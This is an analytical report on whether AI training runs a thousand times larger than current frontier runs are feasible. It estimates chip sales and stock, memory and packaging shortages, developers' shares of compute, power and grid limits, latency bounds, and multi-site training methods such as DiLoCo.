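Nvidia's datacenter revenue, which includes networking equipment, was $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026, according to *Google Launches TPU 8t, 8i Chips Targeting Nvidia’s $193.7B Data Center Market*. That is 1.68 times the previous year's $115.3 billion. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, in line with the trend since 2023, Nvidia's sales of computing power grew about 2.5-fold.

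Estimates for other companies rest on less evidence. Google doesn't disclose how many of its TPU chips it buys, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom, and the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a figure from Amazon for Trainium2 and on outside analysts for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows how much such estimates can change. In January 2026, new assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying raised the estimate of total TPU computing power by 36%. In March, Epoch AI used Amazon's figure to cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million.

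Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold either way from the central estimate. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a stock of chips larger or smaller than expected by a factor of 1.5 would move the date of a thousandfold larger training run by only about five months.

### Why the number of chips isn't enough

A million chips can provide very different amounts of computing power. The next table gives each type of chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, measured in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's price estimates.

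| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | $10,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1 | $22,000–35,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | $33,000–42,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | $2,700 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | $15,000 |

Nvidia sold about as many H20s in the last quarter of 2024 as Google bought of the TPU v5e, but the H20s added less computing power and cost several times as much. Counting chips would also miss much of the recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Google had moved to faster models.

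The measure ignores differences in memory, networking and software, so two chips with the same rating may not be equally useful. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed usually matters more than memory speed. It is less reliable for inference.

### Sales and stock

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 13 million of them Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took only weeks. But overheating racks delayed many of the first GB200 systems for months after delivery.

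People often mistake the growth rate of quarterly chip sales for that of the stock, the total number of chips sold so far. The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips in 2022 and 2023 with its totals for later years.

| Year | H100-equivalents sold | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 5.6× |
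| 2024 | 5 million | 6.7 million | 4.3× |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 3× |

The count starts in 2022 and leaves out some manufacturers until 2024, so it exaggerates the early growth. It also includes retired chips, but this makes little difference because most of the chips counted are always recent.

Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, from 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If sales grew at a constant rate for long enough, the stock of chips would grow at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows later, because the chips from earlier years are few compared with current sales. If chip makers sold exactly as much in 2026 as in 2025, the stock would still grow by two-thirds.

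Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in a year. It was about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so it reached about 31 million by mid-2026. A three-month training run with a thousand times Grok 4's compute would need 80 million H100-equivalents, or 2.6 times the mid-2026 total. A thousand times the compute of the largest 2026 models would need 206 million, or 6.6 times that total.

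Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026 but has since started shipping the chips.

Broadcom's figures suggest the opposite. Its 2 million H100-equivalents were probably a bit under 25% of world sales that quarter, if total sales stayed on trend. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its next quarter. The company was also starting to ship the next TPU for inference and OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

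Forecasts for later years differ widely. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, Google projects 4.3 million TPUs in 2026, 10 million in 2027 and more than 35 million after that. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives production forecasts of about 4 million for 2026, 5 million for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. At Broadcom's recent average of 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the 2027 forecasts come to 25 million and 12.5 million H100-equivalents.

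### What limited production

Making an AI chip requires logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced ones. HBM, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, is a stack of memory chips that supplies the logic dies with data. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS, which puts them side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon.

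Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phone and computer chips, but they couldn't get more packaging or memory this way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

Packaging limited chip supply more than memory did until early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and memory became the main shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips also need more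 memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

Some of the extra memory in 2025 came from a one-time shift of supply from Chinese to American buyers. Chinese customers had been buying large amounts of HBM, including an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone. American export controls then stopped those sales, and the four American companies took up the supply. They have little left to take from other buyers, so their chip output can now grow only as fast as memory makers expand, unless chips need less memory for the same computing power.

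In May 2026 all three memory makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Advanced logic chips may also become scarcer, because Rubin will compete for TSMC's newer 3-nanometer production.

The smaller target, 80 million H100-equivalents, would take about 32 million B300s, with 9.1 billion gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, that memory would cost about $137 billion, four times what the world spent on HBM in 2025. The larger target would need about $350 billion of HBM, ten times the 2025 market. Developers could spread the purchases over several years, but they would also need memory for their other chips.

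### Who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of it is used for ordinary cloud work or for recommending posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading AI developers used, regardless of who owned it. The table adds estimates for 2024 and uses 16 million H100-equivalents as the number in operation at the end of 2025.

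| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of operating chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
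| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | | 38% |

The five developers' combined computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so their share of all chips sold rose from about 22% to 31%.

OpenAI's figure of 1.74 million chips is the most reliable because it is based on the company's own disclosure that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that capacity to a chip count using the chips Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate from OpenAI's spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. OpenAI's share is usually given as 10% to 15% of chips in operation, so applying it to all 20 million chips sold gives 2 to 3 million, which is too high. With 1.74 million chips, OpenAI's entire fleet could have performed about 1.1e28 FLOP in three months of FP8 training, somewhat less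 than the 1.3e28 to 1.9e28 implied by 2 to 3 million chips.

The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were probably running. Google has disclosed that roughly half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used about a third of that half, mostly to run its models for business customers, and a little over half of the other half. DeepMind's share of Google's chips could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

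Developers then divide their chips between research, training and inference. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 share went to experiments rather than the final training of models that OpenAI released. Anthropic spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. DeepMind may have used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research, though the evidence is weak. Meta and SpaceXAI don't publish how they divide their computing power.

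Final training runs have often used only a small part of a company's chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. It later built a cluster of 100,000, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. That was less than 5% of Meta's 700,000 or more H100-equivalents.

SpaceXAI could have been an exception, since most of its chips were in two large datacenters near each other. But besides renting capacity to Anthropic, SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from October 2026. This will reduce the number of chips available to SpaceXAI, although Colossus 2 is still growing.

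### From world stock to one run

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how small a share of the world's chips one training run can take. The next table narrows from the world's chips to those used in that run, with rough figures for mid-2026. The figures assume that OpenAI's computing power kept growing about fourfold a year and that half of it still went to research and training.

| Mid-2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of operating chips |
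|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in operation | 25 million | 100% |
| Used by OpenAI | 3.5 million | 14% |
| Used by OpenAI for research and training | 1.7 million | 7% |
| Used to train GPT-6 Astra | 0.25 million | 1% |

Training Astra therefore used about 7% of OpenAI's chips and 1% of the world's. If OpenAI trained it early in the year, when both totals were smaller, the shares would be up to twice as large.

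Earlier runs took similar shares. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were equivalent to about 7,900 H100s, or just under 3% of the computing power sold in 2022. Their share of the world's stock of chips was smaller, because companies were also using older chips. If xAI trained Grok 4 on all 200,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in the first half of 2025, it used 2% to 3% of the chips sold by then. The largest runs' share of the stock shows no sign of rising. These runs have grown because the stock has grown, and because they have lasted longer and used lower precision.

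### When one run could have 80 or 206 million

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow as follows.

| Year | H100-equivalents sold | Stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 83 million | 136 million |
| 2028 | 208 million | 344 million |
| 2029 | 520 million | 864 million |
| 2030 | 1.3 billion | 2.2 billion |

The smaller target is about as many H100-equivalents as the whole industry would sell in 2027, and the larger one is about as many as it would sell in 2028. A single run would get only part of the stock, so the next table gives the dates when 5%, 10% or 30% of the stock would be enough for each target. The dates allow one quarter for installation. The last two columns assume that sales growth slows after 2026 to 2× or 1.49× a year. The lower rate is what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped growing.

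| Target and share of stock | Stock needed | Sales grow 2.5× a year | 2× from 2027 | 1.49× from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million, 30% | 267 million | End of 2028 | Spring 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 80 million, 10% | 800 million | Early 2030 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 80 million, 5% | 1.6 billion | Late 2030 | Late 2031 | Early 2034 |
| 206 million, 30% | 687 million | Start of 2030 | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 |
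| 206 million, 10% | 2.1 billion | Early 2031 | Early 2032 | Late 2034 |
| 206 million, 5% | 4.1 billion | End of 2031 | Early 2033 | Mid-2036 |

At Astra's share of 1%, and with sales still growing 2.5-fold, a three-month run could start in late 2032 for the smaller target and late 2033 for the larger. A run a thousand times the size of GPT-4's needs only 3.2 million H100-equivalents, which would be 1% of operating chips by early 2029.

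A 30% share looks very unlikely under conditions like today's, because no developer has half that much in total. Even 10% would take about 70% of the chips OpenAI was estimated to have in mid-2026, leaving too few for its users and experiments.

Those shares would be easier to reach if a few developers used most of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's stock and grow fourfold a year while the total stock triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If they split that evenly, each would have 40%. A run using 5% of the world's stock would then take an eighth of one company's chips, not much more than the share Astra probably used, and a run using 10% would take a quarter.

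The fastest column also depends on rapid growth in spending. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending must rise about 68% a year for sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold. The hyperscalers' capital spending has recently grown about that fast, but Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this will continue after 2026. The industry's yearly spending on AI chips and datacenters would have to rise from roughly $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $4 trillion in 2029 and about $8 trillion in 2030. If spending grows more slowly, the slower columns are more realistic, and a run with 5% of the world's chips would reach the smaller target between late 2031 and early 2034.

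## Calculations of the limits set by power, chips and communication

Chip sales can show when enough chips might exist for a training run a thousand times larger, but a developer also has to power those chips and make them work together. Engineering studies estimate each physical input separately and calculate the largest training run it would allow. An Epoch AI study of this kind, published in August 2024, concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, 400 times Grok 4's and about 150 times the outside estimate for the largest models of 2026.

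### The four limits in the 2024 study

The largest runs at that time had used about 5e25 FLOP. Epoch AI put the growth in training compute at fourfold a year, which would bring the largest runs to 2e29 FLOP after six years. It then calculated whether power, chip manufacturing, data or communication delays would stop the growth before that point. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| Limit | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
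|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | 20–600 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 40–4,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 200–10,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 120–400,000 |
| Communication delays (latency) | Nine months at most | 3e30 to 1e32 | 6,000–200,000 |

For power across several sites, Epoch AI started from the total capacity of American datacenters, about 40 GW in 2024. At 15% growth a year, this would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one run:

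30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

That would be enough for 2e29 FLOP, which Epoch AI expected to need about 6 GW. It compared this run with Llama 3.1's, which drew 27 MW. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, because chips would be four times as efficient, FP8 would double their speed, and the run would last three times as long. Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days, so the 2030 run would take about seven months. To finish in three months, it would need about 15 GW, even with the chips planned for Shackelford.

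Epoch AI expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production more than the supply of silicon. Based on manufacturers' plans, it assumed that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. One run would again get about 26% of the total. The central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP. As an upper bound, Epoch AI calculated that the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP if TSMC used all its advanced production lines for AI chips until 2030.

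Power was most likely to limit training runs first, followed by chips. Epoch AI thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies supply energy and only a few make advanced chips. Data was the most uncertain limit. Its estimated range covered more than three orders of magnitude and started below the range for chips, so a shortage of data could come first. Latency was the most distant limit.

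A training run with a thousand times Grok 4's compute would take 5e29 FLOP, which is above the range for a single campus but within the ranges for several sites and for chips. The same is true of the larger target of 1.3e30 FLOP, although it is close to the top of the range for power.

### How the assumptions compare with 2026

These were forecasts made in 2024, and several of their assumptions already look wrong.

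| Quantity | Assumed in 2024 | Estimate in 2026 | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power in the United States | 30 GW in 2030 | 21–28 GW already | Raises it |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.28× a year | 1.4× a year for leading chips | Raises it |
| Computing power of chips sold | 1.9–2.9× a year | 2.5× a year | Little change |
| Share of all chips in one run | 26% (16–40%) | About 1% for GPT-6 Astra | Lowers it |
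| Length of the largest runs | 2–9 months | Undisclosed, often assumed to be 3 months | Unclear |

AI datacenters have grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. The sites it now tracks have 19.6 GW of facility power and about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the rest of that capacity uses power at the same rate, the world has about 43 GW, and an American share of half would be 21 GW. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) give a higher figure in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. In early 2024 their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast that American AI power demand would pass 28 GW by 2026, and they judged that forecast "very accurate." By either estimate, the United States has reached most of the study's 2030 figure about four years early.

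Developers use a far smaller share of the world's chips for one run than the 26% the study assumed. OpenAI used about 14% of the world's operating chips in mid-2026, so it couldn't have put 26% into one run even if it had stopped everything else. But the study was about what would be feasible, and a developer could choose to use a much larger share than 1%. At Astra's share, the 9e29 FLOP that Epoch AI calculated from chip production would fall to about 3.5e28, or 70 times Grok 4's compute.

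The forecast for the runs themselves has held up well. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 would lead to about 9e26 FLOP in September 2026, and Astra probably used somewhat more. In its later report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considered continued growth to 2030 feasible, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### How much power the largest runs will need

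In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast how much power developers would want for their largest runs. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is the resulting white paper. The power of a run grows with its compute, but more efficient chips and longer runs both reduce it. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, for example, power grows

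4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 2.8-fold a year

Epoch AI estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs will probably grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, reaching between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. An earlier Epoch AI paper extrapolated the size of the largest clusters and projected 9 GW for June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Both figures are projections of demand, so they don't show that anyone can supply this much power.

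Astra's cluster would have drawn about 0.3 GW at Abilene's ratio of chips to facility power. If power per run grows from that level at the forecast rates, it will reach between 7 and 21 GW by mid-2030, slightly above the original range. The target of a thousand times Grok 4's compute would need 38 GW for a three-month run, or about 16 GW for seven months. The larger target would need about 41 GW for seven months. Chips made after 2028 would reduce both figures.

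### Grid connections and equipment

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's datacenters to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' report on its November outlook, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025. A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average of 114 GW, so a 38 GW training run would use a third of that power while it ran.

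*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the November outlook also counts 93 large AI sites, with a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW. The 38 GW run would need three-quarters of that capacity, and all of it would supply only half of 98 GW. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned datacenters would need more power than all users there now draw at peak.

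Companies can add generating capacity quickly, but connecting it to a large new customer is slower. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to the magazine Works in Progress. But before a utility connects a datacenter, it has to study whether the local grid can carry the load and then build whatever is missing. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that American requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. New transmission lines typically take about ten years.

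More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This figure includes solar farms, batteries and datacenters, and developers eventually withdraw most of the power projects in US grid queues. The agency estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term.

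Flexible connections could help datacenters, because grids have spare capacity except at times of peak demand. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to datacenters willing to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That is twice the 38 GW target, but spread over the whole country.

Equipment is scarce too. *The Great Power Up*, by the American law firm Foley, reports that waiting times for large transformers have grown from months to years and that gas turbines and gas engines are even harder to get. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

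Datacenters also put unusual demands on this equipment. The chips in a training run compute together and then wait together, so their power use can change abruptly. The IEA describes repeated swings of more than half a site's rated server load within a second. It expects operators to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth these swings.

Some communities oppose nearby datacenters, as shown by the lawsuit over the turbines at Southaven and the ban on future datacenters at Lordstown. The IEA reports growing resistance over electricity prices and the environment, and says acceptance of the industry will depend on visible local benefits. Opposition can rule out a location or delay a permit, but there is little evidence yet on how much capacity it has stopped nationally.

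### Can builders pay to get around the grid?

Electricity supply is the tightest limit on American computing capacity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS argues that a company can fill a building with chips in months, while utilities plan over many years and hesitate to build lines for a customer who might leave or go bankrupt.

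Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, agree that datacenters will need more than the grid can supply, but they don't conclude that the demand will go unmet. They expect buyers to pay a premium for power that is available quickly or independent of the grid. A developer can afford to do so because electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI's 2024 figure for building a gas plant is about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture the carbon dioxide. The IEA estimates that a datacenter with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and changes in load. For 38 GW, the plants would therefore cost

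38 million kW × $900 × 1.3 to 1.7 ≈ $44 billion to $58 billion

This is about 5% of the $1.1 trillion the datacenters would cost. Running the plants for three months would add less than $4 billion. Turbines have probably become more expensive since 2024, but even at the price with carbon capture, the plants would add no more than 15% to the cost of the datacenters.

Spending more can't immediately produce more turbines, however. The IEA expects datacenters to have between 15 and 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Allowing for the extra capacity, this could supply 9 to 21 GW of demand, shared among all companies. Only about a fifth of the American projects had started land clearing or construction when the agency checked them by satellite. The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is faster than the grid for large numbers of datacenters, since everyone is ordering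 from the same manufacturers.

The largest sites provide evidence for both positions. SpaceXAI brought in its own turbines and took Colossus 2 to about 1 GW in 1.3 years, while Meta has had to wait for gas plants at both Prometheus and Hyperion. Developers can therefore get around the grid for a gigawatt or two, with some risk of delay. Larger amounts are much harder to supply. Even if on-site gas reaches the top of the IEA's range by 2030, one company would need about three-quarters of it to get 16 GW. All of it would supply little more than half of 38 GW, so the rest would have to come through the grid. The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010, so expansion on this scale has a precedent, but manufacturers would first have to increase production.

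### Why a run can't use unlimited chips

Even with unlimited power and chips, a developer couldn't finish every training run in a day, because some of the work has to happen in order.

Each training step processes one batch of data and starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so it can't begin until that step has finished. More chips can make each step faster, but they can't run the steps at the same time.

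A developer can train in fewer steps by using larger batches. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best direction to adjust the parameters, much as a larger sample makes an opinion poll more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough, more data in the same batch adds little, and the developer would do better to take another step. Researchers call this point the critical batch size.

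Each step also has a minimum duration. A model consists of layers, and data has to pass through them one after another, forwards for the prediction and then backwards to calculate the adjustments. If many chips share the work of a layer, they have to exchange results before the next layer can start. These signals take time however fast the chips are. The minimum length of a run is therefore

(tokens ÷ batch size) × number of layers × delay per layer

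Epoch AI estimated the delay from measurements on Nvidia hardware. Each layer involves four matrix multiplications in sequence, and the data passes through the layer twice, so there are eight multiplications in total. Starting each one takes about 4.5 microseconds, and sharing its result among the eight chips of one server takes about 9.2 microseconds. The delay is therefore 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds per layer.

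Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 microseconds and assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, 20 tokens per parameter and a run of nine months. The largest model that fits has 700 trillion parameters and 14 quadrillion tokens of data:

14 quadrillion tokens ÷ 60 million per batch ≈ 230 million steps

9 months ÷ 230 million steps ≈ 0.1 seconds per step

0.1 seconds ÷ 120 microseconds ≈ 850 layers

Training this model would take 6 × 700 trillion × 14 quadrillion, or about 6e31 FLOP. A larger model would need more steps and more layers, so its training would take longer than nine months no matter how many chips the developer had.

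The result is sensitive to both the delay and the batch size. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. The minimum training time then grows with parameters to the power of 4/3, while compute grows with their square, so

largest run ∝ (training time × batch size ÷ delay per layer)^1.5

In a very large cluster, chips in many different servers have to share each layer, and Epoch AI estimated a delay of about 400 microseconds. This delay lowers the limit to about 7e30 FLOP. Larger models can probably use larger batches, and doubling the useful batch size raises the limit 2.8-fold. After allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI gave a range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

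The larger target, 1.3e30 FLOP, is also below this range, but only by a factor of 2.3 at the lower end. Whether a run of that size would fit into three months depends on the critical batch size. Epoch AI's more recent work uses a study by Bergsma and colleagues (2025), which suggests that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data. For a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, it would be 1.1 billion tokens, 18 times the earlier assumption. Scaling that example up to 1.3e30 FLOP gives about 10,000 trillion tokens in batches of 2.5 billion, or 4 million steps, so each step could last 1.9 seconds. A model with 850 layers and a delay of 400 microseconds per layer needs only 0.34 seconds per step, so the run would fit easily. With batches of 60 million tokens, each step could last only 0.05 seconds, which is enough for about 115 layers. Nobody has published a test of the critical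 batch size near this scale.

Communication can make a training run inefficient well before it makes the run impossible. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI paper, on the hardware of the time, moving data would take longer than the arithmetic in runs above about 2e28 FLOP, which is also the target of a thousand times GPT-4's compute. Utilization would then fall, so the developer would need more chips and power for the same run.

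Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs directly, compared with eight in the servers that Epoch AI assumed, so more of the data exchanged between GPUs can stay inside the fastest part of the network. Developers can also write faster communication software, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, or build models with fewer layers.

### Training across several sites

No planned campus has 38 GW of power, so a run of that size would have to use many sites. The simplest way to divide the work is to put a complete copy of the model at each site. After every step, the sites exchange and combine their calculated adjustments to the model, called gradients. Only this exchange has to cross long distances, because the much more frequent exchanges within each layer stay inside one site.

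Epoch AI worked through an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity, that together provide 10 GW of power. A 4,800 km loop of fiber-optic cable would connect them. With current Nvidia chips at 30% utilization, the network could perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute. The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

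With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would have 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add at most 5% to the training time, so each exchange could take no more than about 250 milliseconds. Light in a fiber takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the loop. Most of the remaining time goes into sending the gradients, at 16 bits per parameter:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

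Six petabits (six million billion bits) per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the datacenter buildings. The chips would cost a further $150 billion.

The same method applies to a run of 5e29 FLOP, a thousand times Grok 4's compute. If parameters and data both grow 3.2-fold and the critical batch size grows with the square root of the data, the model has 228 trillion parameters and each step lasts about 2.7 seconds. Keeping the overhead to 5% would require about 33 petabits per second. The 2024 study projected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030. At 20 petabits per second, the overhead would rise to about 8%, a small loss for a run of this size.

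The calculation assumes that the links are reliable and that every site keeps pace. Each additional site is another place where a failure could stop the whole run. The developer would also need permits in many states for the datacenters and the cables between them.

### Exchanging data less often

Another approach, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, reduces the need for fast links by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, between exchanges. Senghaas (2025) describes it as a combination of two optimization procedures. One adjusts each local copy at every step, and the other occasionally combines the changes from all the copies into a new shared model. If the sites in Epoch AI's example exchanged data every 100 steps instead of every step, they could keep the overhead at 5% with about 50 terabits per second, roughly the capacity of a single large network switch.

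The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same data. In a 2024 test by the company Prime Intellect, a model with 1.1 billion parameters needed about 20% more compute when four groups of chips exchanged data only every 125 steps. It isn't clear whether that percentage would be higher or lower for a model thousands of times larger.

The table lists some of the largest public demonstrations. Nvidia's test used the standard method of exchanging data after every step, while the others used methods that send less data.

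| Demonstration | Date | Parameters | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | Computers around the world |
| Nvidia's long-distance test | May 2025 | 340 billion | Two datacenters 1,000 km apart |
| DiLoCoX | June 2025 | 107 billion | Clusters with slow connections |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | Volunteers' computers |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, by Google | April 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States |

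In *Import AI 418*, Clark (2025) considered the distributed training system DiLoCoX significant because earlier distributed runs had reached only about 10 to 30 billion parameters. The company 0G, which promotes DiLoCoX, reports 357 times the throughput of ordinary synchronization. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers designed to keep training when some hardware fails. Blockchain News reports that this system trained a model more than 20 times as fast as ordinary methods over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

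These speed comparisons show how badly ordinary synchronization works over slow links, but they don't measure how much is lost compared with training at a single site. Parameter counts can be misleading, because a short test with a large model takes far less compute than full training. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet, with up to 40 billion parameters, had used a thousand times less compute than Grok 4.

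Developers have gone further with their own datacenters and fast private links. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings, and it has trained models across more than one campus. Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites to do the same. Neither company has published how much efficiency was lost in any of its largest runs, so the 5% overhead in Epoch AI's example remains a calculation.

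### Whether a giant campus is still necessary

A thousandfold larger run could be split across distant sites instead of drawing 38 GW on a single campus. Fast private links between sites are affordable, and the calculations show no physical reason why the sites couldn't train one model together. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because each site can generate attempts independently. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, the distance between sites should matter less.

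Developers will probably still build very large campuses, because a single site is simpler to run and would also suit a future training method that needs more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to combine sites only when they must, most likely for runs above 10 GW. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, also expects spread-out computing to supplement the giant clusters without replacing them.

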